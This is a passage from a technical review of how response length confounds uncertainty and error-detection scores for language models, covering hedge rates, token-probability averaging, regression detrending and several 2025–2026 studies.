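$$\text{score}_i = a + b\,\text{correct}_i + c\,\log L_i + \text{model}_i + \text{question}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\text{correct}_i$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and $L_i$ is the response's length. The model and question terms give each model and each question its own average score, and $\varepsilon_i$ is what remains unexplained. The coefficient $b$ is the difference in score between correct and incorrect responses after adjusting for the other terms, so it is negative when the score is higher for errors. Unlike detrending, this regression leaves the score unchanged.

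In the example with 200-word and 400-word responses, incorrect responses contain 3.5 hedges on average and correct ones 2.67, a difference of 0.83. The incorrect responses are also 83 words longer on average, and each word adds 0.01 hedges. Length therefore accounts for the whole difference, and a regression that adjusts for the number of words would give $b = 0$. The adjustment depends on assuming the right relationship between length and hedges. If hedges grow in proportion to length but the regression uses the logarithm of length, $b$ can include some of the effect of length. Comparing responses within length bins avoids this assumption, but lengths still vary somewhat within each bin.

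In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) fitted this regression to published traces from open reasoning models. The score was the number of hedges per 1,000 characters, counted from a list that included "wait", "actually" and "hmm". On H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles about transforming grids, $b$ was −0.435 (standard error 0.128). Incorrect traces therefore contained about 0.4 more hedges per 1,000 characters than correct traces of the same length (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.69).

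On Cortes, a set of two-choice questions about relations, $b$ was −0.817 with a standard error of 0.834. The estimate is larger in magnitude than on H-ARC, but it is imprecise because each model made only five to eight errors. The confidence interval runs from −2.45 to +0.82, so the data are compatible with no difference or with one several times as large as on H-ARC.

The H-ARC result is good evidence that hedging can carry information beyond length, but it doesn't show how useful that information is. The same difference in averages can give a high or a low AUROC, depending on how much individual traces vary.

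Wang's result also seems to conflict with the finding by Nyandwi and colleagues that a reasoning model's expressions of doubt did not help identify which of its repeated attempts at a problem were wrong. But each model in Wang's data attempted each puzzle once, so the regression compares different models on the same puzzle. If a puzzle is harder for one model than for another, that model could be more likely both to hedge and to fail. Nyandwi and colleagues compared attempts by a single model, which rules out this explanation.

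Other trace features behaved differently on the two tasks. On Cortes, the share of repeated five-word sequences was 7.4 percentage points higher in incorrect traces than in correct ones. On H-ARC, it was 1.6 points lower, although that difference could be chance. The difference in the ratio of distinct words to total words also changed direction between the tasks. A detector tuned on one task could therefore give repetition the wrong sign on another.

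Wang also found that, with the puzzle held fixed, correct H-ARC traces were about 24% shorter than incorrect ones. People, by contrast, spent about 27% longer on successful attempts at the same puzzles than on failed ones, partly because some gave up early. On Cortes, the models' correct traces were longer than their incorrect ones when Wang analysed the models alone, but shorter when the analysis included people. Each model made only five to eight errors on Cortes, too few to settle the direction.

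### When doubt itself makes a response longer

Both methods hold length fixed, which removes real signal when doubt makes a response longer. If length depended only on doubt, all responses of the same length would reflect the same amount of doubt, so even a perfect measure of doubt would look useless.

A simple model shows the size of this effect. Suppose doubt follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and its average is 1 higher for incorrect responses. Length is doubt plus a habit of wordiness, which is unrelated to correctness and has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. A score that measures doubt perfectly then has an AUROC of

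$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\right) = 0.76$$

over all responses, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Among responses of exactly the same length, its AUROC is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

| Variation in habit ($\sigma$) | AUROC of length | Perfect doubt score, all responses | Perfect doubt score, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
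| 1 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The AUROC of a perfect doubt score falls more when length follows doubt more closely. In the middle row, where length has about the same AUROC as in the tests by Braun and colleagues, the perfect score's AUROC falls by 0.07. A drop of that size therefore doesn't prove that a score measures length instead of doubt. TokUR's drop of 0.094 is a little larger, and TokUR also sums over tokens, which is a separate reason to expect a drop.

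The performance that remains after matching on length is more informative. U-Lens, at 0.692, must measure something that length does not capture. It could still be measuring the difficulty of the question, because 3,000-token responses to an easy question and a hard one can fall in the same bin.

Matching on length can also create a misleading association. In the same model, two responses of equal length can differ in how much of that length comes from doubt and how much from habit. The one with more habitual wordiness has less doubt and is more likely to be correct. A feature that follows habit, such as a count of stock phrases, would be higher in correct responses even though it is unrelated to correctness overall. A result below chance at equal length may therefore come from the matching.

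Some evidence suggests that doubt makes models write more. When Braun and colleagues pushed a model's activations towards doubt, it hesitated and lost confidence even on simple questions. Wang suggests that a reasoning model may keep writing for as long as another step seems likely to improve the answer, which produces long traces on problems it never solves. Training might also reward features of long responses for their own sake, in which case the extra length would be habit. Comparing finished traces cannot separate these explanations.

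### Adding filler to a fixed answer

The clearest way to test how length affects a score is to add text while keeping the answer the same. Braun and colleagues did this with Gemma 4 and 24 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow. They first had the model answer without reasoning. Then they put a counting sequence ("1, 2, 3, 4...") where the reasoning would go, lengthened it in 100 steps up to 20,000 tokens, and rescored the same answer each time. At every length they checked that the model would still have given that answer.

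The scores moved in different directions because they combine the tokens differently. Suppose the original text has $T$ tokens with an average uncertainty of $a$, and the filler adds $n$ tokens with an average of $f$. Then

$$\text{sum} = Ta + nf, \qquad \text{average} = \frac{Ta+nf}{T+n}$$

As a response gains more filler, its total uncertainty keeps growing, while its average uncertainty per token approaches that of the filler. For example, if 100 tokens have an average uncertainty of 0.5 and the filler adds 900 tokens at 0.01, the sum rises from 50 to 59 and the average falls from 0.5 to 0.059.

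- **Rising.** Summed negative log-likelihood, which is the negative logarithm of sequence probability, and TokUR both add a positive amount for every token.
- **Falling.** Average negative log-likelihood, average entropy and two related averages, Self-Certainty and DeepConf, fell towards the filler's low value, because a model can easily predict the next number when counting.
- **Nearly constant.** The probability of the first token doesn't depend on what follows it. The activation part of U-Lens comes from a single position at the end of the reasoning, and it changed modestly before levelling off.

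The test covered only the activation part of the U-Lens score. The full score multiplies that part by average entropy, so it should fall along with the other averages. The test also left out semantic entropy, because new samples could have changed the answer.

The question, the answer and its correctness all stayed the same, so the inserted text must have caused the changes. This is stronger evidence than any comparison of natural responses. It shows that averaging does not make a score independent of length, even though it stops the score from growing with every token.

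However, models don't normally reason by counting to several thousand. Ordinary wordy text is less predictable, so averages would fall less and sums would rise faster. The filler also contains no hedges, so it would leave a hedge count unchanged and push a hedge rate towards zero, whereas natural wordiness tends to add hedges. The experiment measures how the scores change, not how well they detect errors, since an equal shift in every response's score leaves the AUROC unchanged.

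### Suppressing and injecting phrases

Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, changed the wording of traces instead of padding them. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen option after the words "So, the answer is". They used seven models and 21,500 multiple-choice questions, and fitted a regression that predicted confidence from how often each phrase of one to five words appeared in the trace. They scaled the phrase counts so that longer traces would not automatically get larger values.

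In R1 Qwen, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, some phrases that sound hesitant predicted high confidence. "Really stuck" predicted low confidence, as a reader would expect, but "options hmm" and "answer wait let" predicted high confidence. The researchers removed some common words before forming the phrases. A detector that treats every "hmm" and "wait" as a sign of doubt would mismeasure this model's confidence.

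To test for causation, Ozaki and colleagues took the five phrases that most strongly predicted high confidence for each model and prompted the model either to avoid them (suppression) or to use them (injection). The models were already overconfident, so if the phrases raise confidence, suppression should lower the calibration error and injection should raise it.

| Model | Calibration error: original / suppression / injection | Accuracy: original / suppression / injection |
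|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen | 0.334 / 0.318 / 0.312 | 0.627 / 0.630 / 0.616 |
| R1 Qwen3 | 0.198 / 0.166 / 0.167 | 0.759 / 0.826 / 0.815 |
| Nemotron | 0.415 / 0.334 / 0.409 | 0.510 / 0.553 / 0.496 |
| Phi-4 | 0.199 / 0.194 / 0.209 | 0.795 / 0.734 / 0.714 |
| GPT-oss | 0.191 / 0.191 / 0.197 | 0.783 / 0.795 / 0.791 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.329 / 0.205 / 0.245 | 0.274 / 0.501 / 0.297 |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 / 0.128 / 0.132 | 0.660 / 0.654 / 0.245 |

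Suppression lowered the error in six models, as expected. But injection also lowered it in five, although the paper describes the models as becoming more overconfident. Since the two instructions are opposites, their shared effect probably comes from something they have in common, such as a longer and more unusual prompt.

The clearest case is Phi-4 mini, whose accuracy fell to 0.245 with injection, about chance on questions with four or five options. Its average confidence was at most 0.377, because the gap between average confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the calibration error. The injection was meant to raise confidence, but it apparently disrupted the model.

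The wording of the suppression prompt mattered too. With a prompt that only listed the phrases, apparently without mentioning overconfidence, Nemotron's calibration error fell by 0.011 instead of 0.081, and Qwen2.5's by 0.042 instead of 0.124. Much of the improvement in these models therefore seems to come from parts of the original prompt other than the list of phrases.

A second method lowers the probability of the phrases while the model writes, without changing the prompt. A moderate penalty reduced the calibration error in several models and mostly preserved accuracy, which is better evidence that the phrases matter. Banning the phrases completely did not help consistently and sometimes reduced accuracy substantially.

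The suppression and injection prompts also changed the length of the traces, and suppression made them considerably shorter. Ozaki and colleagues therefore compared confidence at equal lengths and found almost the same values with these prompts as with the original one. They conclude that length does not explain the changes in confidence. However, if confidence at a given length is almost the same with and without the phrases, it is hard to see what effect the phrases had on average confidence. Some of the change in calibration error probably came from changes in accuracy rather than confidence.

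The model writes the text in this experiment, so the text is closer to normal output than counting is. This also gives the researchers less control, because each intervention changed the phrases, the length and the accuracy together. The results are evidence about whether wording influences a model's confidence, which is a separate question from whether a hedge count detects errors.

### One solution at four lengths

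If extra words caused errors, a wordier version of the same solution should lead to more wrong answers. Wang and Reid (2026) tested this in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They extracted the steps of each reference solution and had a language model write them out at four levels of wordiness, with average lengths from 19 to 285 words. They cut each text off before the final step, gave it to one of six models and had the model complete "The answer is". Each condition had about 1,100 problems.

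Longer versions led to more correct answers. From the shortest level to the longest, accuracy rose from 48% to about 81% for Mistral-7B and from 97% to about 99% for a Qwen3 model. An uncertainty score that rises with length would have increased even though errors became less common. For example, at a constant rate of one hedge per 100 words, the expected number of hedges would rise from 0.2 to 2.9 while Mistral's error rate fell from 52% to about 19%.

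Another version padded the shortest text with fluent sentences that contained no reasoning. It averaged about 119 words, close to the third level's 139. Accuracy with this filler was within 5 points of accuracy with the shortest version for all six models, and within about 1 point for three of them. Accuracy with the third level was 2 to 25 points higher than with the filler. The benefit therefore came from the content of the extra words, and irrelevant words did little harm.

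Whether greater length raises or lowers accuracy depends on the task. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need general knowledge, the longest version reduced accuracy by about 4 points for two of four models. In a separate test, the researchers compressed models' own 300-word traces to about 27 words and detected no loss of accuracy, although with 300 questions they could have missed a loss of a few points.

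Because the researchers chose the wording, this design can show the effect of length and wording on accuracy. But a supplied solution is a poor imitation of a model's own reasoning, because it is based on a correct reference solution and so contains no doubt or wrong turns. In a pilot test on 335 wordy rewrites, none began with a token the model would have written. The experiment therefore shows that wordiness does not have to cause errors, but it does not explain why models write more when they are wrong.

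### Short and long traces with the same plan

Wang and Reid also varied length without rewriting anything. They sampled each of 25 models many times on the same question and paired a short trace with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. A language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden. On MATH-500, the longer traces were 1.9 percentage points more accurate than the shorter ones for models in the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, 0.5 points less accurate for thirteen other reasoning models and 0.4 points more accurate for models without reasoning training. When a second model judged the plans, the differences were +3.2, −0.7 and −2.4 points.

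Before the pairing, longer traces from Qwen3-4B were less often correct, with a correlation of −0.25 between length and accuracy. Among traces with the same plan, the correlation was close to zero. The habit route predicts this result, since the extra words varied without affecting correctness.

The pairing has the same weakness as length bins. An uncertain model may abandon one plan and try another, which makes the trace longer. Such a trace would rarely match a short one that kept to a single plan, so the pairs probably leave out much of the extra length that uncertainty causes. The result suggests that wordiness within a plan is almost no help in predicting errors, but it doesn't show how well changes of plan predict them.

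Length may still cause some errors directly in long answers. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* introduces SALT, a benchmark of six generated tasks, each with a single correct long text as its answer. The researchers altered parts of an answer during generation, which let them separate later errors caused by mistakes already in the text from a limited loss of accuracy as the answer grew. In the biographies that Zhao and colleagues studied, inserted mistakes made almost no difference to the facts that followed. Later parts of a SALT answer may depend more on earlier parts than the facts in a biography do.

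Wang proposes an experiment that would measure the effect of a model's own extra reasoning. Researchers would randomly assign different token limits to repeated runs of the same model on the same question, then ask for an answer when the model finishes or reaches its limit. The quantity of interest is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{do}(B=b), \text{model}, \text{question})$$

where $B$ is the token limit and "do" means that the researchers set it, so neither the model's doubt nor the difficulty of the question can influence it. If accuracy rises with the limit, the extra reasoning helps on average, even if many long traces still end in error. If accuracy levels off while traces keep growing, the extra text adds little. Wang also suggests measuring hedging and repetition at each limit, which would show whether hedges keep accumulating after further reasoning has stopped improving the answer.

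## Averaging and regression for scores built on token probabilities

Wang's experiment would require running the model many times on every question, which few developers have the resources to do. Developers usually correct the uncertainty score for response length instead. If the score is built on token probabilities, they either divide it by the length or use regression to estimate the typical score for a response of that length and subtract that estimate.

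### Why sequence probability falls with length

Sequence probability is the product of the token probabilities, each below 1, so it falls as an answer gets longer. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a sequence probability of $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ and a fifty-token answer has $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$.

Taking logarithms turns the product of token probabilities into a sum. The loss of token $t$ is $\ell_t = -\ln p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave it. A token at 0.9 has a loss of 0.105, so ten of them add up to 1.05 and fifty to 5.27. As an answer gets longer, its probability shrinks exponentially and its negative logarithm grows linearly, as *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) explains. A ten-token answer with every token at 0.7 has a summed loss of 3.57, so sequence probability ranks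 it as safer than the fifty-token answer, even though the model was less sure of each token.

There are also more ways to phrase a long answer than a short one, and the model divides its probability among them. The exact wording of a fifty-word explanation can be extremely improbable even if all the likely wordings have the same meaning.

### Averages per token

The usual remedy is to divide by the number of tokens $L$. This gives the mean loss, which is the mean log-probability with its sign reversed:

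$$\text{mean loss} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\ell_t, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{mean loss}}$$

If every token has probability 0.9, the mean loss is 0.105 and the perplexity is 1.11, whatever the response's length. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a third measure, the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 in this example. All three measures rank responses in the same order from most to least confident.

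Mean token entropy averages a different quantity. At each position it takes the entropy of the model's whole prediction:

$$\text{mean token entropy} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} H_t, \qquad H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\ln p_t(v)$$

where $v$ runs over all candidate tokens. Suppose the model writes a token to which it gave a probability of 0.5. The loss is 0.69 whatever happened to the other half. The entropy is 0.69 if one rival had all of it, but 3.00 if a hundred rivals shared it equally.

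Length normalisation came to language models from machine translation, where systems that searched for the most probable translation favoured short ones. Kenton Murray and David Chiang addressed this bias in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018). Search algorithms often divide the summed log-probability by $L^{\alpha}$, where $L$ is the output length, so that $\alpha = 0$ leaves the sum unchanged and $\alpha = 1$ gives the average. By 2020, translation researchers were using mean log-probability and mean token entropy to estimate translation quality without a reference translation. According to Ielanskyi and colleagues, Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales then popularised length normalisation for uncertainty scores, and it spread to semantic entropy.

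Ielanskyi and colleagues call length normalization an ad hoc solution, and it can change a result considerably. Suppose a model gives two conflicting answers, one with five tokens at probability 0.8 each and one with twenty tokens at 0.9 each. Their sequence probabilities are 0.33 and 0.12, so the short answer gets 73% of the weight in semantic entropy. Length normalization replaces these with the geometric means of the token probabilities, 0.8 and 0.9, which reduces the short answer's weight to 47%.

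### How averaging dilutes a decisive doubt

An average treats all tokens as equally informative. *LBR* (2026), a paper on models that recommend products, identifies this as the main flaw of length normalisation. In most answers, a few tokens matter far more than the rest. In the train example, correctness depends on whether the model writes 145 or 135.

Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.1 and every other token 0.99. The mean loss is $(2.303 + 9 \times 0.01)/10 = 0.239$ in a ten-token answer but only 0.033 in a hundred-token answer. The second figure is less than a third of 0.105, the mean loss of an answer in which every token has probability 0.9 and none is seriously in doubt. The summed loss reflects the unlikely token better, at 2.39 for the short answer and 3.30 for the long one, but the ninety extra tokens add 0.90 to the long answer's sum even though they are harmless.

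If ordinary tokens have a loss of $b$ and one token has a loss of $d$, the average is

$$b + \frac{d-b}{L}$$

so it falls towards $b$ as the response gets longer. The same happens if every response starts with an uncertain token and then settles down.

One alternative is a weighted average such as TokenSAR, which Ielanskyi and colleagues describe and which gives more weight to tokens that matter more to the meaning. If the decisive token gets half of the total weight, the weighted loss in the example is 1.16 at both lengths. Finding the decisive token is the difficult part, and the method needs a second model that compares meanings to do it.

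### Measured slopes

In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured how much such scores still depend on length. They used three open models with eight or nine billion parameters and eight sets of translations into English. They also tested two of the models on XSum (one-sentence summaries of news articles) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). For 2,000 random items from each dataset, they fitted a straight line predicting the score from response length. The table gives the slopes for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers rescaled the data, so a slope is not a change per token, but its sign and rough size can be compared across rows.

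| | Czech to English | XSum | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability (summed loss) | 0.467 | 0.142 | 0.418 |
| Perplexity (mean loss) | −0.070 | −0.261 | −0.109 |
| Mean token entropy | −0.083 | −0.283 | −0.098 |
| Quality of the response | −0.032 | 0.062 | −0.277 |

In all 24 combinations of model and translation set, longer translations looked more uncertain by sequence probability and slightly less uncertain by the two averages. On XSum, the averages depended on length more strongly than sequence probability did. For Gemma 2 9B, the slope of uncertainty against length on XSum was 0.054 for sequence probability and −0.295 for perplexity.

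The last row shows how a good score should change with length. On GSM8K, longer responses were more often wrong, so uncertainty should rise with length. The sum rises, but the averages fall. On XSum, longer summaries were slightly better, so uncertainty should fall slightly with length.

Vashurin and colleagues treat translation quality as independent of length. They write that most slopes of quality against length were not statistically significant, but in their results 45 of 72 have a p-value below 0.05. Most of these slopes are small, but the steepest, −0.176, is about as steep as the steepest for perplexity in translation. The assumption is therefore reasonable for sequence probability, whose slopes run from 0.203 to 0.631, but weaker for the averages.

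### Subtracting the fitted line

The correction in UNCERTAINTY-LINE is a form of detrending. On a set of responses without labels, it fits

$$\hat u(y) = \alpha|y| + \beta$$

where $|y|$ is the length of response $y$ and $\hat u$ is the uncertainty score to expect at that length. The corrected score is the difference between the actual and the expected one:

$$u^{\text{deb}}(y) = u(y) - \hat u(y)$$

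Suppose the fitted line is $0.5 + 0.01L$. The expected score is then 1.5 for a 100-token response and 2.5 for a 200-token response. If their actual scores are 1.8 and 2.2, their corrected scores are $+0.3$ and $-0.3$. The shorter response is unusually uncertain for its length, even though its raw score is lower.

This also removes any real relation between length and error. For summaries and mathematics, the researchers therefore fit a second line on responses with quality labels, $\hat q(y) = \delta|y| + \gamma$, and use

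$$u^{\text{deb}}(y) = u(y) - \hat u(y) - \hat q(y)$$

Subtracting the expected quality raises a response's uncertainty score relative to others if responses of its length tend to be worse. If the expected accuracy is 0.8 at 100 tokens and 0.6 at 200, the two corrected scores become $-0.5$ and $-0.9$. The order stays the same, but the gap narrows from 0.6 to 0.4.

The result depends on the units of the uncertainty score. Dividing all the uncertainty scores by ten leaves their ranking unchanged, but the two residuals become $+0.03$ and $-0.03$. The corrected scores become $-0.77$ and $-0.63$, and the longer response is now the more uncertain one. The second formula therefore requires uncertainty and quality to be on comparable scales.

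### Gains by method and task

Translation quality is a matter of degree, so Vashurin and colleagues used the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) instead of AUROC. They discard the most uncertain responses first and track the average quality of those that remain. The area under this curve is then compared with the areas for random discarding and for a perfect ranking:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{area}_{\text{score}} - \text{area}_{\text{random}}}{\text{area}_{\text{perfect}} - \text{area}_{\text{random}}}$$

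A random score has an expected PRR of 0, and a perfect score has a PRR of 1. The table shows how much the correction raised PRR on average. COMET and MetricX are automatic metrics of translation quality. The last three scores need several sampled responses.

| Score | Translation (COMET) | Translation (MetricX) | XSum | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
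| Perplexity | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Summed loss, averaged over samples | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Mean loss, averaged over samples | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

A third translation metric, XComet, gave nearly the same gains as COMET. Sequence probability improved unevenly. Its PRR with COMET for Llama rose from 0.19 to 0.47 on Finnish to English but fell from 0.43 to 0.41 on one of the two Russian sets.

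Combining averaging and regression gave the best results. Over the eight translation sets, Llama's average PRR with COMET rose from 0.37 to 0.46 for sequence probability, from 0.41 to 0.49 for perplexity and from 0.44 to 0.55 for mean token entropy. Word overlap depended little on length to begin with, and its PRR sometimes fell, for example from 0.46 to 0.40 on one of the German sets.

The translation metrics may share a length bias with the scores, like the estimators that Zhang and colleagues tested. A metric that gives long translations lower marks would understate the benefit of correcting sequence probability and overstate the benefit of correcting the averages. COMET gave slightly lower marks to longer translations in 23 of 24 settings, so this bias may explain part of the difference between the first two columns.

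On GSM8K, the correction did not improve the sequence-probability score, which already rose with length, as errors did. It improved the two averages, raising the performance of mean token entropy on Gemma from 0.29 to 0.40. But the correction used quality labels to estimate how error depends on length, information the raw scores lacked. The added term is a length-based predictor of error and may account for most of the gain. The paper reports no length-only baseline that would settle this.

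### Limits of a straight line

Vashurin and colleagues also tried quadratic and cubic fits on the translations. For Llama's mean token entropy, the average PRR with COMET was 0.55 with a straight line, 0.48 with a quadratic and 0.55 with a cubic. For sequence probability, it was 0.46 with the line, 0.49 with the quadratic and 0.48 with the cubic. The line is a reasonable default, although the researchers warn that it may not suit dialogue or multi-step reasoning, where uncertainty can rise and fall.

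A linear correction can also distort the scores. If the average falls as $1/L$, as in the dilution formula, it drops steeply at first and then flattens. A straight line fitted to it is too low for the shortest and longest responses and too high in between, so the correction makes medium-length responses look too certain.

Subtraction also leaves the spread of scores at each length unchanged. If token losses vary independently, the standard deviation of their sum grows with $\sqrt{L}$, so corrected scores for 400-token responses are twice as spread out as those for 100-token responses. Long responses are then overrepresented at both ends of the ranking, and a high threshold flags a larger share of them than of short ones. Dividing each corrected score by the standard deviation expected at its length would fix this.

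Padding can also distort the corrected score. With the fitted line $0.5 + 0.01L$, adding 100 tokens raises the expected score by 1.0. If those tokens are predictable filler with a loss of 0.002 each, they raise the actual score by only 0.2. The corrected score therefore falls by 0.8, and the padded answer looks more certain than the original. An operator has to fit a new line whenever a change to the model or the prompt changes the style of responses.

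### When averaging makes detection worse

On mathematics problems, response length can provide most of a score's signal, and averaging removes it. In *TokUR*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared summed and averaged versions of several scores, as well as length alone, on three sets of mathematics problems. Their own score, also called TokUR, did much worse when Braun and colleagues compared responses of similar length. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.2-1B, with the averaged version before the summed one.

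| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.554 / 0.794 | 0.690 / 0.737 | 0.538 / 0.826 |
| TokUR | 0.571 / 0.806 | 0.709 / 0.751 | 0.562 / 0.836 |
| Self-Certainty | 0.712 / 0.238 | 0.734 / 0.344 | 0.719 / 0.213 |
| Length alone | 0.763 | 0.657 | 0.787 |

Averaging brought the performance of log-likelihood close to chance on the two harder sets. The larger Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with the performance of log-likelihood falling from 0.814 to 0.554 on MATH500. Zhang, Shi and colleagues conclude that length biases the summed scores favourably in this task.

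The summed scores beat length by only 0.03 to 0.05 on the two harder sets, but by 0.08 to 0.09 on GSM8K, where even the averages beat length. Token probabilities therefore seem to add more on the easier problems.

Self-Certainty behaves the opposite way because it measures confidence. Each token adds a positive amount that depends on how far the model's prediction is from uniform, so the sum makes long responses look confident. Reversing the sign of the summed score gives AUROCs of 0.762, 0.656 and 0.787, within 0.001 of those for length alone on all three sets, so the sum apparently measures little more than the number of tokens.

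In the paper's main results, TokUR is a sum while log-likelihood is an average, and TokUR scores 0.806 on MATH500 against 0.554 for log-likelihood. When both are sums, TokUR's lead shrinks to 0.012. Nearly all of its apparent advantage came from comparing a sum with an average, not from the random changes to the model's weights that distinguish TokUR.

The same researchers do average TokUR when they use it to choose among many answers to one question. Because every candidate answers the same question, length cannot act as a proxy for the question's difficulty.

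### Short answers and long reasoning

Some scores need normalisation for a purely numerical reason. Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *UMPIRE*, score questions about images, audio and video by sampling $k$ responses and computing

$$V = U + \alpha\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i)$$

Here $U$ measures how widely the responses spread in the model's internal representation, $p_i$ is the sequence probability of response $i$, and $\alpha$ balances the two terms. With raw probabilities, the second term estimates the chance that two sampled responses differ.

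For long responses, the second term no longer separates more probable responses from less probable ones. A 1,740-token response with every token at 0.9 has a probability of about $10^{-80}$, so $1-p_i$ is 1 to within rounding error, as it would be with every token at 0.8. Lau and colleagues therefore recommend the raw probability for short answers and the geometric mean $p_i^{1/N_i}$ for long ones, where $N_i$ is the number of tokens. Alternatively, they suggest scoring only the final answer. A summed loss doesn't have this problem, because it keeps growing instead of levelling off.

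Normalising made little difference on five sets of short-answer questions about images. Raw probabilities gave the higher AUROC on three sets and normalised ones on two, and no difference exceeded 0.010. On two sets that required long reasoning, with responses averaging 1,740 tokens, the normalised version reached 0.745 and 0.740, compared with 0.724 and 0.725 for the best competing method. The researchers report no unnormalised version for these two sets, so the advice to normalise scores for long responses rests mainly on the arithmetic.

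### Combining the mean with the maximum

The most uncertain token in a response cannot be diluted. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine its entropy with the mean in what they call the Calibrated Entropy Score:

$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{F_0(\bar h)\cdot F_0(h_{\max})}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the mean token entropy of the response and $h_{\max}$ is its highest token entropy. $F_0(x)$ is the share of tokens in a reference set of correct responses whose entropy is at most $x$, so applying it to $\bar h$ and $h_{\max}$ puts both on a scale from 0 to 1. A second version uses all responses as the reference set, so it needs no labels.

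The two parts of CES tend to err in opposite directions because, in long responses, dilution lowers the mean and the extra tokens raise the maximum. But $F_0(h_{\max})$ has little room to vary in long responses. If the entropies are independent, as the paper assumes, its typical value for a correct response is 0.93 at ten tokens and 0.993 at a hundred. If a decisive doubt raises $F_0(h_{\max})$ from 0.95 to 0.999 and $F_0(\bar h)$ from 0.38 to 0.40, CES rises only from 0.60 to 0.63.

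Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight question-answering datasets, with 500 responses for each combination. CES beat response length in 85% of the comparisons, but its advantage over mean token entropy was small. For Llama-3-8B, the version of CES without labels was better than mean token entropy on five datasets and worse on three, with differences in AUROC from −0.008 to +0.021. The split was the same for GPT-4o-mini. The standard errors of the individual AUROCs were mostly above 0.02, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

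The test probably overstates CES's performance slightly, because the researchers built the reference set from the same responses they scored. They also used the same 80 experiments to confirm that their formula was the best of 44 variants. All the datasets call for short answers, with a limit of 128 or 256 tokens, and the researchers warn that the score is weak below ten tokens. CES has not yet been tested on long reasoning traces, where dilution is worst.

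### Choosing a correction

The conflicting results make more sense if a score should change with length as much as the error rate does, rather than not at all. In translation, error depends little on length, so averaging followed by a regression works well. On mathematics problems, long responses are more often wrong, so averaging or a regression without the quality term would remove a useful signal.

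A developer can check this by plotting the score and the error rate against length for a few hundred labelled responses from the intended model and task. If the error rate is flat, regression on unlabelled responses takes little work and is likely to help, especially when applied to an averaged score. If the error rate rises with length, the summed score is a good starting point, but it has to predict errors better than length alone to justify using token probabilities.

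When an answer's correctness depends on one number or name, scoring only those tokens is the better remedy. In the train example, remarks about timetables after "145" would not affect its probability, but remarks before it could, because the model predicts each token from the text before it.

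## Hedge rates and the hedge-to-verification ratio

A hedge count has no token probabilities to average, but developers can still divide it by the number of words, sentences, steps or checking phrases, all of which grow with the text. This table compares the first three divisors for invented traces in which hedges occur at random, on average once per 100 words.

| | 400 words | 800 words, more steps | 800 words, longer steps |
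|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 20 of 20 words | 40 of 20 words | 20 of 40 words |
| Steps | 10 of 40 words | 20 of 40 words | 10 of 80 words |
| Hedges | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Hedges per 100 words | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sentences with a hedge | 18% | 18% | 33% |
| Hedges per step | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Only the rate per 100 words is the same for all three traces. The share of sentences with a hedge rises when sentences get longer, and hedges per step rise in proportion to words per step. Dividing by steps therefore corrects for a trace having more steps but not for it having wordier steps. The rate per step also depends on layout, because layout affects how many steps are counted.

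### Rates per word and per sentence

A rate per word removes the effect of length only if hedges are equally common throughout the trace. Suppose every trace begins with 200 words that restate the problem without hedging, then hedges twice per 100 words. A 400-word trace has 4 hedges, or 1 per 100 words, and a 1,000-word trace has 16, or 1.6 per 100 words. The rate rises with length even though the style is the same. To address this, Wang used a rate and also included length in the regression. The higher hedge rate in incorrect H-ARC traces remained significant after correction for testing eight combinations of feature and task. The rate of explicit self-corrections, such as "scratch that", did not differ clearly between correct and incorrect traces on either task.

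In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 responses per question from two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models and compared responses to the same question. Relative to their length, incorrect responses contained more hedges ("perhaps", "might") and more of what they call thinking markers ("wait", "however").

Difficulty cannot explain this difference, because both groups answered the same questions. The result also goes further than the test by Nyandwi and colleagues, who recorded only whether a trace expressed doubt. However, incorrect responses from reasoning models were also longer, so if the hedge rate rises during a trace, length could still explain some of the gap.

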